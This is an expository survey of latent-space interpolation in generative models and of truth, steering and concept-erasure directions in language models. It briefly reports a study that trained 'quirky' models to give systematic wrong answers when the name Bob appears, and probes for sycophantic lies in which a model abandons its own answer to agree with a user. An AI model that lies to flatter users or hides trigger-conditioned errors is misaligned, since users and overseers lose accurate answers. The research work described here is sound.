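Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues therefore decoded 5,000 random codes up to 1,000 times each, and 73.9% of the codes produced a valid molecule. A code with even a 1% chance of producing a valid string would almost certainly do so in 1,000 attempts, so about a quarter of the codes had almost no chance of producing one. The codes came from the distribution that training had encouraged, so a normal length did not guarantee a valid output here either. For a second autoencoder, trained on 108,000 smaller molecules,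 79.3% of the codes produced a valid molecule.

The team used slerp to walk between molecules because, as White argued, a straight line may cross a region of low probability. They show smooth transitions between two drugs but do not report how the share of valid strings changes along the path. They also discarded invalid strings, so readers cannot tell from a finished walk how many attempts each step took.

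As a check, they decoded a code many times and encoded the resulting molecules again. The most frequent molecule tended to be the one whose new code was closest to the original, so the decoder usually returned a molecule that belonged near that point. Li and colleagues could encode their sharpened chairs in the same way and compare their distances to the two parents with their distances to unrelated chairs.

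Some of the molecules that passed the parser still contained groups of atoms that would make them unstable or hard to synthesise. A search for better molecules can also leave the region where codes decode reliably. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design* (2017) describes how an optimiser working on such codes picked points in "dead regions" far from the training data, which decoded to invalid structures.

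## Ghosting in a picture of a shadow and a video of a car

Walks between images can fail for reasons other than random noise. For example, in a row of five pixels, an image with a bright object at pixel 2 is (0,1,0,0,0), and one with the object at pixel 4 is (0,0,0,1,0). Their average, (0,½,0,½,0), shows two objects at half brightness with a gap between them. An image with the object halfway between the two positions would be (0,0,1,0,0), but no weighted average of the two originals puts any light at pixel 3.

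This is the clearest case of ghosting. When the two objects overlap, averaging them looks like blur. For example, an object covering pixels 1 to 3 and one covering pixels 2 to 4 average to (½,1,1,½,0), a single object with soft edges. Researchers use "cross-dissolve", "cross-fade", "blur" and "superposition" for what people loosely call ghosting.

### Leaving the manifold and blending

An autoencoder can avoid the ghost if its code stores the object's position. If the two codes are 2 and 4, their midpoint is 3, and a decoder that draws an object at the given position correctly draws it at 3.

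A linear decoder cannot do this. It only multiplies the code's numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results, so it always turns the average of two codes into the average of two pictures:

g(½z₁ + ½z₂) = ½g(z₁) + ½g(z₂)

A linear decoder would need a code of at least four numbers to draw all five positions exactly, even with a fixed offset for each pixel. With a shorter code, the decoder must therefore be nonlinear to draw them, but with a long code it can act almost linearly between two codes.

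The arrangement of the codes also matters. Suppose a network places an object's positions around a circle of radius 1. Two positions 120 degrees apart have the codes (1,0) and (−0.5,0.87), and the position halfway between them has the code (0.5,0.87), at 60 degrees. Averaging the two codes gives (0.25,0.43), which is also at 60 degrees but only half as far from the centre, where no training picture has its code. Averaged noise codes also lose length, but here the loss comes from how the network arranged the positions.

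A decoder that used only the angle would still draw the right picture at that midpoint, but the object would move unevenly along the walk. Four equal steps along the line change the angle by 19, 41, 41 and 19 degrees. If the two codes are 170 degrees apart, the middle fifth of the line covers 133 of those degrees, so the object would seem to jump.

The result depends on whether the line leaves the data manifold and on what the decoder does there. If an autoencoder rebuilds real pictures accurately but its midpoint decodes to a ghost, the midpoint cannot be the code of a real picture, so the line must have left the manifold. The decoder is acting almost linearly if the decoded midpoint closely matches the pixel average of the two end pictures. If the decoded midpoint contains marks that appear in neither end picture, the code is probably in a region where training did not determine the output.

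### The shadow of a pole

In *Autoencoder Image Interpolation by Shaping the Latent Space*, Oring, Yakhini and Hel-Or (2020) built a scene in which the correct pictures are known. A single light casts the shadow of a vertical pole on a flat plane, seen from above. They moved the light around the pole in steps of 5 degrees, at eight heights between 45 and 80 degrees, giving 576 pictures that differ only in the shadow's direction and length.

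Averaging two of these pictures pixel by pixel gives a cross-dissolve, in which one shadow fades out while another fades in. Linear interpolation between their codes in an ordinary autoencoder gave much more realistic results, but they still had visible artefacts.

To see why, Oring and colleagues trained autoencoders with codes of only two or three numbers, which they could plot. Two quantities describe the light, so the codes of the real pictures form a surface. In both plots this surface was uneven and bent, so straight lines between its points often left it. Decoding one code on the surface gave a proper shadow, while decoding one off it gave an unrealistic picture.

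### A critic that guesses the proportions

An autoencoder's usual training does not involve mixed codes at all. Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, added them, together with a second network called a critic. Each training step works as follows:

1. Encode two pictures and mix their codes, with a share α of one and 1 − α of the other. The share α is a random number between 0 and ½.
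2. Decode the mixture.
3. Train the critic to guess α from the decoded picture alone.
4. Train the autoencoder to rebuild its inputs and also to make the critic guess 0, the correct answer for an unmixed picture.

Mixing the five-pixel pictures with α = 0.3 gives the fade (0,0.7,0,0.3,0), and the critic can read 0.3 from the fainter object. It can't recover α from a single full-strength object at pixel 3, because that could also be an unmixed picture. The autoencoder can therefore lower its penalty by producing realistic pictures instead of fades.

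To measure the effect, Berthelot and colleagues used 32 by 32 pixel pictures of a 16-pixel line running outward from the centre. Only the angle varies, so a correct walk turns the line evenly from one angle to the other by the shorter route. They gave each walk two scores, both of which are 0 for a perfect walk. The distance score is the average mismatch between each decoded picture and the most similar real line. The smoothness score is based on the largest change in angle between neighbouring pictures, as a share of the whole turn.

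| Autoencoder | Distance (× 1,000) | Smoothness | Typical walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.88 | 0.44 | Unrealistic pictures in the middle |
| Dropout (training randomly removes parts of the code) | 2.85 | 0.74 | Sudden switch |
| Denoising (training adds noise to the inputs) | 4.21 | 0.66 | Often a fade, as in pixels |
| Variational | 1.21 | 0.49 | Realistic lines, but an uneven or roundabout turn |
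| Adversarial (a critic compares the codes with a bell-shaped cloud) | 3.26 | 0.14 | Smooth turn, poor pictures in the middle |
| Vector-quantised (rounds codes to entries in a learned list) | 5.41 | 0.77 | Unrealistic pictures in the middle |
| Ordinary, with the critic that guesses α | 0.24 | 0.10 | Smooth and realistic, occasionally the long way round |

Both scores are necessary. The dropout autoencoder repeats the first picture and then switches to the second. This improves its distance score because most of its pictures look like real lines. The variational autoencoder also produces realistic lines, and Berthelot and colleagues conclude that a good model of the data may still give poor walks.

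The critic improved the distance score almost thirtyfold over the ordinary autoencoder. It also improved smoothness, although the penalty doesn't reward it. A sudden switch would incur an equally low penalty, since every picture in it is unmixed. The smooth turns must therefore come from something else in the training, perhaps the difficulty of getting the decoder to fit a sharp jump.

Photographs have no known angle to check against. Berthelot and colleagues judged interpolations between handwritten digits, house numbers and faces by eye. The ordinary autoencoder was the most likely to fade between pictures as if it were mixing their pixels.

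They also tested how well a single-layer classifier could read the digit from the codes of house-number photographs. With codes of 256 numbers, accuracy rose from 23% for the ordinary autoencoder to 85% with the critic. The critic improved both the walks and the readability of the codes, but the two did not go together in the other autoencoders. The adversarial one turned lines smoothly but reached only 23% on house numbers, while the denoising one reached 78% even though it often faded between lines.

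### Straightening the manifold

Oring and colleagues went further and tried to change the shape of the manifold itself, so that straight lines would stay on it. Their training penalty adds three terms to the usual reconstruction error:

- *Realism*: a discriminator tries to tell the decoded mixtures from real pictures, and the autoencoder tries to fool it.
- *Consistency*: encoding a decoded mixture should give back the mixed code that produced it.
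- *Smoothness*: the picture should change at an even rate along the line. The term adds up the squares of the changes, so covering a change of 1 in four equal steps costs 4 × (¼)² = ¼, while a single jump costs 1.

Realism and consistency together straighten the manifold. If the midpoint of two codes decodes to a real-looking picture, and the encoder maps that picture back to the midpoint, then the midpoint is the code of a real-looking picture. When this holds for every pair of codes and every mixture of them, the manifold contains the straight line between any two of its points. Consistency also discourages sudden switches between pictures along the line. If many points on the line decoded to the same picture, the encoder would map that picture to a single code, so most of those points would not be recovered.

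Removing the terms one at a time confirmed these roles. Without the discriminator term, which reduced the error most, the middle pictures had severe artefacts. Without the consistency term, the pictures were fairly realistic but changed abruptly. Without the smoothness term, some neighbouring pictures hardly differed.

They measured error on COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects taken every 5 degrees on a turntable. This let them compare each picture in a walk with the photograph taken at the same angle. In their graphs, for turns of 15 to 80 degrees, their method had the lowest average error of the four they compared, and its error varied least. The other three were an adversarial autoencoder, a type of variational autoencoder and the method of Berthelot and colleagues. On the pole pictures, their method also came closest to changing the direction of the light evenly.

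These results are encouraging, but Oring and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the pictures, so the training set probably included most of the in-between photographs. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the straight line passes near the codes of the right photographs, and is weaker evidence about views the network wasn't trained on.

No training can make the manifold fully straight for a complete turn, either. Turning an object through 360 degrees brings it back to its first view, so the codes form a loop. A straight line between opposite points of the loop crosses the inside, which corresponds to no view on the turntable. The pole pictures have the same problem, because the light's directions form a ring with a hole in the middle, where the light would be directly overhead and the shadow would vanish. Here, though, a decoder could fill the hole with plausible short shadows.

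In Oring and colleagues' pictures of the pole, Berthelot and colleagues' critic produced a cross-dissolve between shadows, the fault it is supposed to remove. Oring and colleagues suggest that when data vary continuously, the artefacts don't reveal the mixing proportion to the critic. This doesn't explain a cross-dissolve, in which the strength of each shadow shows the proportion directly. The critic could also have been too weak because there were few pictures or the settings didn't suit them.

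### A car between two positions

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in a network that predicts video. They trained it on Mountain Car, a simple simulation in which a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. The car's position ranges from −1.2 at the left wall to 0.6, and at each moment the car can push left, push right or do nothing.

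The network predicts the next frame from the current frame and the action. An encoder turns the current frame, a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, into a code of 64 numbers. A recurrent unit combines this code with the action and with its own state from the previous frame. A decoder then produces a correction, which the network adds to the current frame to get the next one.

To find the data manifold, Wurgaft and colleagues recorded codes during 100 runs of the simulation and grouped them by the car's position. They averaged the codes in each group and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They could then move from the code for position −0.4 to the code for 0.4 in 20 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve.

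In frames decoded along the straight line, the car was blurred or in no clear place, then jumped to its destination. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. Over 30 pairs of positions, points on the straight lines averaged 2.22 units from the curve, compared with 0.20 for points on the walks that followed it.

A linear probe accounted for about 95% of the variation in position across the same encoder's codes, so the car's position could be read well along a single direction. Yet moving in a straight line between the codes for two positions gave frames in which the car had no definite position. Both results are possible because the codes lie on a curve. On a coiled spring, for example, a point's height shows how far along the wire it is, but a straight line between two points on the wire passes through empty space.

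The curve in this model also nearly closes on itself. The codes for the left wall and for the goal on the right are neighbours, perhaps because both places look distinctive. A straight line between two codes can therefore be short even when the whole valley lies between their positions. Across pairs of positions, distance along the curve of codes had a correlation of 0.99 with distance along the curve of natural position estimates, while straight-line distance between codes had a correlation of only 0.06.

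Some of this evidence is less independent than it appears. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the blurred car as an "incoherent superposition" of beliefs about its position, and they show that along the straight path the probabilities spread over more positions. But they calculated these probabilities from the distances between the code and points on the fitted curve, without using the decoded picture. A code far from the curve tends to be about equally far from many of those points, so this method almost guarantees that the probabilities spread out. In another test, they adjusted the codes on the straight path until the probabilities matched natural ones, and the codes moved to within 0.29 units of the curve. Matching distances to points on the curve would be expected to move the codes toward it. The blurred frames are better evidence because they come from the decoder, although the published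 frames compare only one pair of positions.

The decoder's design may add to the blur. It outputs a correction to the current frame, so it has to move the car by erasing it in one place and drawing it in another. In the five-pixel picture, the correction that moves the object from pixel 2 to pixel 4 is (0,−1,0,1,0). Adding half of it to (0,1,0,0,0) gives (0,½,0,½,0), the same ghost as before. A weak or uncertain correction would leave part of the car in its old position and draw part of it in the new one.

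In training, the car moves by at most 0.07 between frames, so the decoder learns only small corrections. A walk from −0.4 to 0.4 would need a far larger correction if the starting frame stayed the same. This limitation cannot be the whole cause of the ghosting, because walks along the curve used the same decoder and gave clear frames. Repeating the experiment with a decoder that draws each frame from scratch would show how much the corrections contribute. The team also ran versions of the experiment on language models, where straight paths between days of the week caused similar jumps.

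### Why the shortest path is no cure

Fitting a curve by position requires knowing the position in every frame. Without these labels, an obvious alternative is to look for the path along which the output changes least. This is usually done by measuring how much the decoded picture changes at each step and bending the path to minimize the total. Laine (2018), in *Feature-Based Metrics for Exploring the Latent Space of Generative Models*, points out that this search favours ghosting when the change is measured by comparing pixels.

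In the five-pixel example, moving the object from pixel 2 to pixel 3 changes two pixels by 1 each, a distance of √2, or about 1.4. Moving it on to pixel 4 adds another 1.4, so the whole path is 2.8 long. A direct fade from the first picture to the last is only 1.4 long. If the object moved ten pixels, the path would be 14 long, but the fade would still be 1.4. The fade is the straight line between the two pictures in pixel space, so no path is shorter. A generator may be unable to produce a perfect fade, but the search for the shortest path finds the closest one it can produce.

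When a path is made of separate points, minimising its total length can even turn it into a jump, because the length is smallest when the intermediate points bunch up at the two ends and leave one large step between them. Laine therefore minimised the sum of the squared steps, which spreads the change evenly. This prevents the jump but still favours fading. The smoothness term in Oring and colleagues' penalty is the same sum, computed on pixels, so on its own it would also favour a cross-dissolve. Their discriminator has to counteract this, which may be one reason removing the discriminator did so much damage.

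Laine tested the idea on faces from Progressive GAN. Paths that minimised pixel changes did tend to fade, with low contrast in the middle. Laine then measured change by the activations of VGG-19, the object-recognition network that Upchurch and colleagues used for editing faces. Paths could lower this measure by passing through dark pictures, which reduced the differences between activations. Equalising brightness and contrast before each comparison prevented this, and the resulting paths looked the most natural in the examples. Both the straight paths and the pixel-based ones tended to add features that neither end face had.

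How far a straight line is from the shortest path also varies within a single model. Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, trained a variational autoencoder with two-number codes on handwritten 2s, 4s, 5s and 7s. From each of 1,000 random codes, they took a step of fixed size in the direction that changed the output fastest. They then searched for a bent path between the same two points that changed the output less. Measured by change in the output, the bent paths were on average 10.2% shorter than the straight lines.

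That average applies to a direction chosen to be difficult, so ordinary walks in this model should gain less. But the search did not always find the shortest path, so the true gap may be somewhat larger. The gain also varied widely from place to place. When Michelis and Becker compared two autoencoders on the same 20 pairs of digits, the shortest path for a given pair could be nearly straight in one autoencoder and strongly bent in the other. A few attractive walks chosen by hand are therefore poor evidence that one model is better than another.

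Their work also shows how much the choice of measure matters. When they measured change by a digit classifier's output instead of by pixels, the shortest path passed through as few different digits as possible. This is useful for avoiding stray digits along the way, but the measure does not account for how smoothly the strokes move.

*Feature-Based Interpolation and Geodesics in the Latent Spaces of Generative Models* (2019) optimises the path mainly for realism rather than length. On faces, its paths avoided the regions that decode badly and gave much better pictures than straight lines. The endpoints were chosen so that the straight lines would pass close to the origin, where they do worst, so the improvement is probably smaller for ordinary pairs.

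## True and false statements in language models

A statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" is either true or false, so a truth direction only has to separate the two groups of statements and change which label a model gives. It doesn't need sensible intermediate points, as a walk between two images does. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the mean difference with the direction from a trained classifier. In the larger models they studied, both directions separated true from false statements about equally well, but adding the mean difference usually changed the model's labels more.

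### Statements about cities, words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark built most of their datasets from templates. The statements are about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or whether one number is larger than another. For each set, they made a counterpart by adding "not" or changing "larger" to "smaller". They also joined city statements with "and" or "or", and borrowed three messier collections from earlier work.

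Another 10,000 texts make no factual claims and end in either a likely or an unlikely word. They test whether a direction follows plausibility instead of truth. Plausibility and truth diverge in negated statements, because a language model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Among the negated city statements, the correlation between truth and the probability that the largest model assigned to the text was −0.63.

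Marks and Tegmark studied the three sizes of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To find where the models might represent truth, they gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same statement about Toronto, and checked which replacements moved the answer toward "TRUE". One influential group of activations was over the statement's last word and full stop, so they used the activations from there.

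In the two larger models, the directions carried over well to new topics. Probes trained only on number comparisons, in both wordings, classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whether they used the mean difference, logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) or a method that trains without labels. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be implausible, so the representations must encode more than plausibility.

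### The effect of adding each direction

To test whether moving a statement's representation along the direction changes the model's judgement, Marks and Tegmark gave the model a prompt with two translations already marked true or false, followed by a new one to judge. They added the direction to the representations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. An effect of 0 means that the judgement did not change, and an effect of 1 means that the model became as confident as it is about real statements of the opposite kind.

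| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
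| | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Across all five training sets, including one with only the "larger" statements, the mean difference had the greater effect in 17 of 20 comparisons. The gap was wide in the 13B model and often small in the 70B model.

Higher probe accuracy did not bring a stronger effect on the model's answers. Adding the "smaller" statements to the "larger" ones made the probes more accurate on translations, but in the 13B model it reduced the mean difference's false-to-true effect from 0.71 to 0.26. The direction from likely text also worked surprisingly well, although it is not a truth direction. Truth and plausibility have a correlation of 0.95 among the translations, so a vector that changes only plausibility might change the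 answer.

The comparison also used a shorter vector for the classifier than for the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's vector so that adding it moved the average false statement's score on that probe to the average true statement's score. The classifier's vector is therefore as long as the mean difference times the cosine of the angle between the two. At 45 degrees, for example, it is 71% as long. This shorter length could account for part of the classifier's weaker effect.

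### Why a classifier tilts away from the mean difference

Suppose that the codes in both groups follow a bell curve with the same covariance matrix Σ, which lists how much each coordinate varies within a group and how the coordinates vary together. A score w·x separates the group averages by w·d, where d is the mean difference, and has variance wᵀΣw. The best classifier makes the separation as large as possible relative to the spread, so it maximises

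(w·d)² / (wᵀΣw)

The maximum occurs where Σw is proportional to d, so w points along Σ⁻¹d. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data of this kind, logistic regression finds the same direction.

For example, if Σ = [[2,1],[1,1]] and d = (2,0), then Σ⁻¹ = [[1,−1],[−1,2]] and Σ⁻¹d = (2,−2), which is 45 degrees away from d.

A covariance like this arises if each unit of some unrelated property, such as how familiar the topic is, adds (1,1) to a code, while other noise affects only the first coordinate. The second coordinate then measures the unrelated property, and subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes that property from the score. The average scores stay 2 apart, but the standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 1. With groups of equal size, accuracy rises from 76% to 84%.

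This advantage depends on the unrelated property behaving the same way in new data. If the two coordinates vary independently on a new topic, each with variance 1, the accuracies swap, to 84% for the mean difference and 76% for the tilted vector. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested such a change. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, fitted probes on easy questions that named Alice, and tested them on hard questions that named Bob. The mean difference recovered 69% of the gap between following Bob's errors and following the truth, and logistic regression 68%.

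The tilt is more of a problem when moving a code. Scaled as in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the classifier's vector is (1,−1), which equals (2,0) − (1,1). Adding it makes the full change in truth but also removes one unit of the unrelated property. The effect on the answer depends on how the later layers read the code:

| Weights used by the later layers | Effect of adding (2,0) | Effect of adding (1,−1) |
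|---|---|---|
| (1,−1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 1 |
| (1,2) | 2 | −1 |

The two vectors have the same effect if the later layers use the best classifier's weights. With the last set of weights, the classifier's vector moves the judgement the wrong way, even though those weights would still classify about 62% of statements correctly.

In practice, the angle between the two directions can be small. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine between them of 0.98 to 0.99 for compassion in two models. For honesty, the average cosine was 0.94 in one model and 0.80 (about 37 degrees) in the other, where the groups overlapped more.

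Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, remove the problem of unequal steps by comparing directions at the same side effect. They choose each direction's strength so that it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount. They also test the directions in between, using

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the best classifier, and as λ grows it approaches the mean difference. In the example above, λ = 1 gives the direction (2,−1), which is 27 degrees from d.

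One study tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations of concept and model, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was. The same was true in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers varied the layer. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction had an effect 27–56% stronger than the mean difference did, though this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for reading and steering matched.

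A classifier's direction can also have no effect of its own. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a logistic-regression probe that detects when a model carries an error forward through its written reasoning. Adding the probe's direction changed the error rate no more than adding a random direction.

### Belrose's theorem

Nobody knows which weights a model's later layers use. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a research group, proved a theorem that explains why the mean difference is still a sensible choice.

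The theorem concerns a linear predictor of a yes-or-no label, whose score is β·x + α. The loss function must be convex in the score and must never rise when the score moves toward the correct label. Most standard losses meet both conditions. If the predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, then β·d > 0.

To prove this, suppose instead that β·d is zero or negative. The positive examples then have an average score no higher than that of the negative ones. Now simplify the scores in two steps:

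1. Replace every score by the average for its group. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the expected loss (Jensen's inequality).
2. Replace both group averages by the overall average. The positive examples' score rises or stays the same, and the negative examples' score falls or stays the same, so again the loss cannot rise.

Every example now has the same score, which amounts to a constant guess. The original predictor therefore did no better than a constant, which contradicts the assumption.

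Suppose the later layers apply some unknown β. Truth according to β may differ from the labels, for instance because the labels contain human misconceptions. Adding d still raises the model's score as long as β predicts the labels better than a constant does.

Belrose also proves the converse, that any β with β·d > 0 beats a constant after suitable rescaling and shifting. So the mean difference is the only direction that cannot move the score the wrong way. Any vector that does not point along d would do so for some possible β, as (1,−1) did for β = (1,2).

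The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. The weights β = (0.01,1) also satisfy the condition, but adding (2,0) raises their score by only 0.02, while adding the equally long vector (0,2) would raise it by 2. The theorem also assumes that the model reads the concept linearly, and it does not rule out side effects. Because β·d is the difference between the two groups' average scores, adding d changes every linear score whose average differs between the groups. White's unbalanced smile vector affected gender for this reason.

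### Erasing a concept

The theorem also implies a way to erase a concept. If an edit gives both groups the same centroid, then d = 0 and no linear predictor can beat a constant. In *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, Belrose and colleagues prove that equal centroids are also necessary. They then find the linear edit, with a constant shift allowed, that achieves this with the smallest average squared change. For a yes-or-no concept it simplifies to

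x' = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·d)] d

where μ is the average of all codes and w = Σ⁻¹d. (LEACE uses the covariance of all codes together, but this gives w the same direction.) The formula uses the classifier's vector to measure how much of the concept is present and the mean difference to remove it.

In the example, let the centroids be (1,0) and (−1,0), so μ = (0,0). LEACE changes the code (3,1) to (1,1). Deleting the component along d would give (0,1), a larger change. Over all codes, the average squared change is 2 with LEACE and 3 with deletion.

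The edit can be still smaller if each label is already known. A second EleutherAI post shows that, for groups of equal size, the smallest edit subtracts half of d from every positive example and adds half of d to every negative one. In the example, the average squared change is then 1. However, this edit depends on the label, so it can leave traces of the label in the codes. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited codes often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the originals.

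LEACE also leaves some information behind. Nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of the other more often than not. If one group scores −1, −1 and 2 and the other scores 0, 0 and 0, the averages are equal, but a random member of the second group has a two-in-three chance of outscoring a random member of the first.

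### Replacing one concept with another

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) puts erasure and steering in one framework. Engineers often suppress a behaviour by removing a code's component along the mean difference. *MidSteer* proves that this is the same as LEACE when the codes have mean zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Subtracting twice the component reflects the code, which replaces the concept with its opposite.

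A reflection works in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer instead measures how much of the first concept a code contains and replaces it with the same amount of the second. Formally, it finds the smallest linear edit that gives the codes the same covariance with "horse" that they previously had with "motorcycle". If the second concept is constant, the covariance becomes zero and the method reduces to LEACE.

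The team tested this on Stable Diffusion XL, scoring the pictures with CLIP. For prompts about horses, all the methods raised the motorcycle score from 49 to about 69. For prompts about motorcycles, reflection and a corresponding version of LEACE lowered that score from 71 to 53, while MidSteer left it at 71. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the strongest reported setting of MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.37 to 0.28. Reflection at the same setting did not lower the toxicity score and badly damaged answers about unrelated concepts.

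MidSteer's proofs do not cover the edits that Marks and Tegmark made. Adding the same vector to every code leaves all covariances unchanged, so it cannot meet MidSteer's condition for replacing a concept. Belrose's theorem gives a more relevant guarantee for adding a fixed vector.

### Negations and other kinds of truth

Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann pointed out in 2023 that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark found a related problem in their 13B model. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and then aligned in still later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association. Paris and France are closely associated, but "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is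 not in France" is false. Training a probe on both kinds of statement cancels much of the effect of this association.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success on negations depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. The choice of layer also matters a lot. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, they ranked nearly all the false negated statements above the true ones, while in the middle layers they handled negations well.

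The wording of the prompt also changed the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Probes also transferred poorly to harder statements. A probe trained on statements that count the cities in a list of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking). A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so truth was still partly readable from them, but along a different direction.

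These failures do not prove that there is no general truth direction, because training on one kind of statement may not find it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics mostly worked on the other four kinds, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the kinds they tested do share a direction for reading truth. Ying and colleagues also found directions that worked for only one kind.

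The shared direction was not useful for steering. Ying and colleagues measured how strongly Llama 3.1-8B preferred the right answer to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth multiplied the odds in favour of the right answer by about 1.05 on average, while the shared direction multiplied them by about 0.93. Both effects are small. Not every specific direction raised the odds, and the one for sycophantic lies lowered them more than the shared direction did. All these directions came from classifiers, so the tilt alone cannot explain why some raised the odds and others lowered them. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shared direction may be a mixture of the specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's answers.

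### Whether an edit shows where a concept is

Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that even if an edit at one place in a network makes its answers more truthful, we cannot conclude from this that the network represents truth there.

They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens). Following an earlier method, they chose the 16 heads where probes best separated true answers from false ones and added a mean difference at each. This made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the chosen heads initially seemed special.

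Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best edit at each set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, the trained edit worked about as well as retraining the whole model, but trained edits at random heads often worked just as well. They next tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had high probe accuracy. Edits in many places can evidently push the output toward truthful answers, whether or not the network normally represents truth there.

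This objection applies most strongly to trained edits, because training can find any change that produces the desired output. Marks and Tegmark chose where to edit by swapping in activations from real statements, and they used mean differences that were not trained to change the answer. Their evidence is therefore stronger than a successful trained edit alone, but it does not show that the model uses this one direction for truth.

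*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about mean differences for a range of behaviours. The mean differences had an average effect of 0.124, while three kinds of control vector had average effects close to zero. One kind had the same length as the mean difference, another came from shuffled labels, and the third disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the mean difference did. The effect therefore depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the model, but another direction could still produce the same behaviour.

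## Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can find a truth direction by comparing true statements with false ones, but emotions such as fear and pride have less obvious opposites, so it is less clear which examples to subtract. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) faced this problem for 171 emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The Anthropic team computed one direction per emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model the company released in 2025. They then tested whether they could use the directions to detect emotional content in text and to change the model's choices.

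### From stories to directions

The extraction has five steps:

1. *Write stories.* For each emotion, the model wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's fence. This gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so that the direction would not simply represent the word. All emotions shared the same topics, so the topics cancel in the later subtraction, as gender did in White's balanced smile vector.
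2. *Record activations.* The team ran each story through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token on. An activation depends only on the text up to that point, and the emotion may not be apparent in the opening words.
3. *Average over stories.* Averaging 1,200 stories reduces the influence of incidental details in any one of them.
4. *Subtract the mean over all emotions.* This removes what all the stories have in common, such as being short fiction about a person.
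5. *Project out neutral variation.* This removes properties that also vary in unemotional text.

Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

### The average emotion as the contrast

Because the groups are the same size, subtracting the mean of all 171 emotions gives the same direction as subtracting the mean of the other 170. The "sad" direction therefore describes how sad stories differ from the average emotional story. Subtracting the mean of unemotional text instead would give a different vector.

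Suppose a code has two numbers, one for how emotional a text is and one for how pleasant the emotion is. Joyful stories average (4,2), proud ones (4,1) and sad ones (4,−3), while neutral text averages (0,0). If we subtract the neutral average, the joyful and sad vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.45, because both contain 4 units of emotionality. If we instead subtract the mean of the three emotions, (4,0), the joyful and sad vectors become (0,2) and (0,−3), which point in opposite directions.

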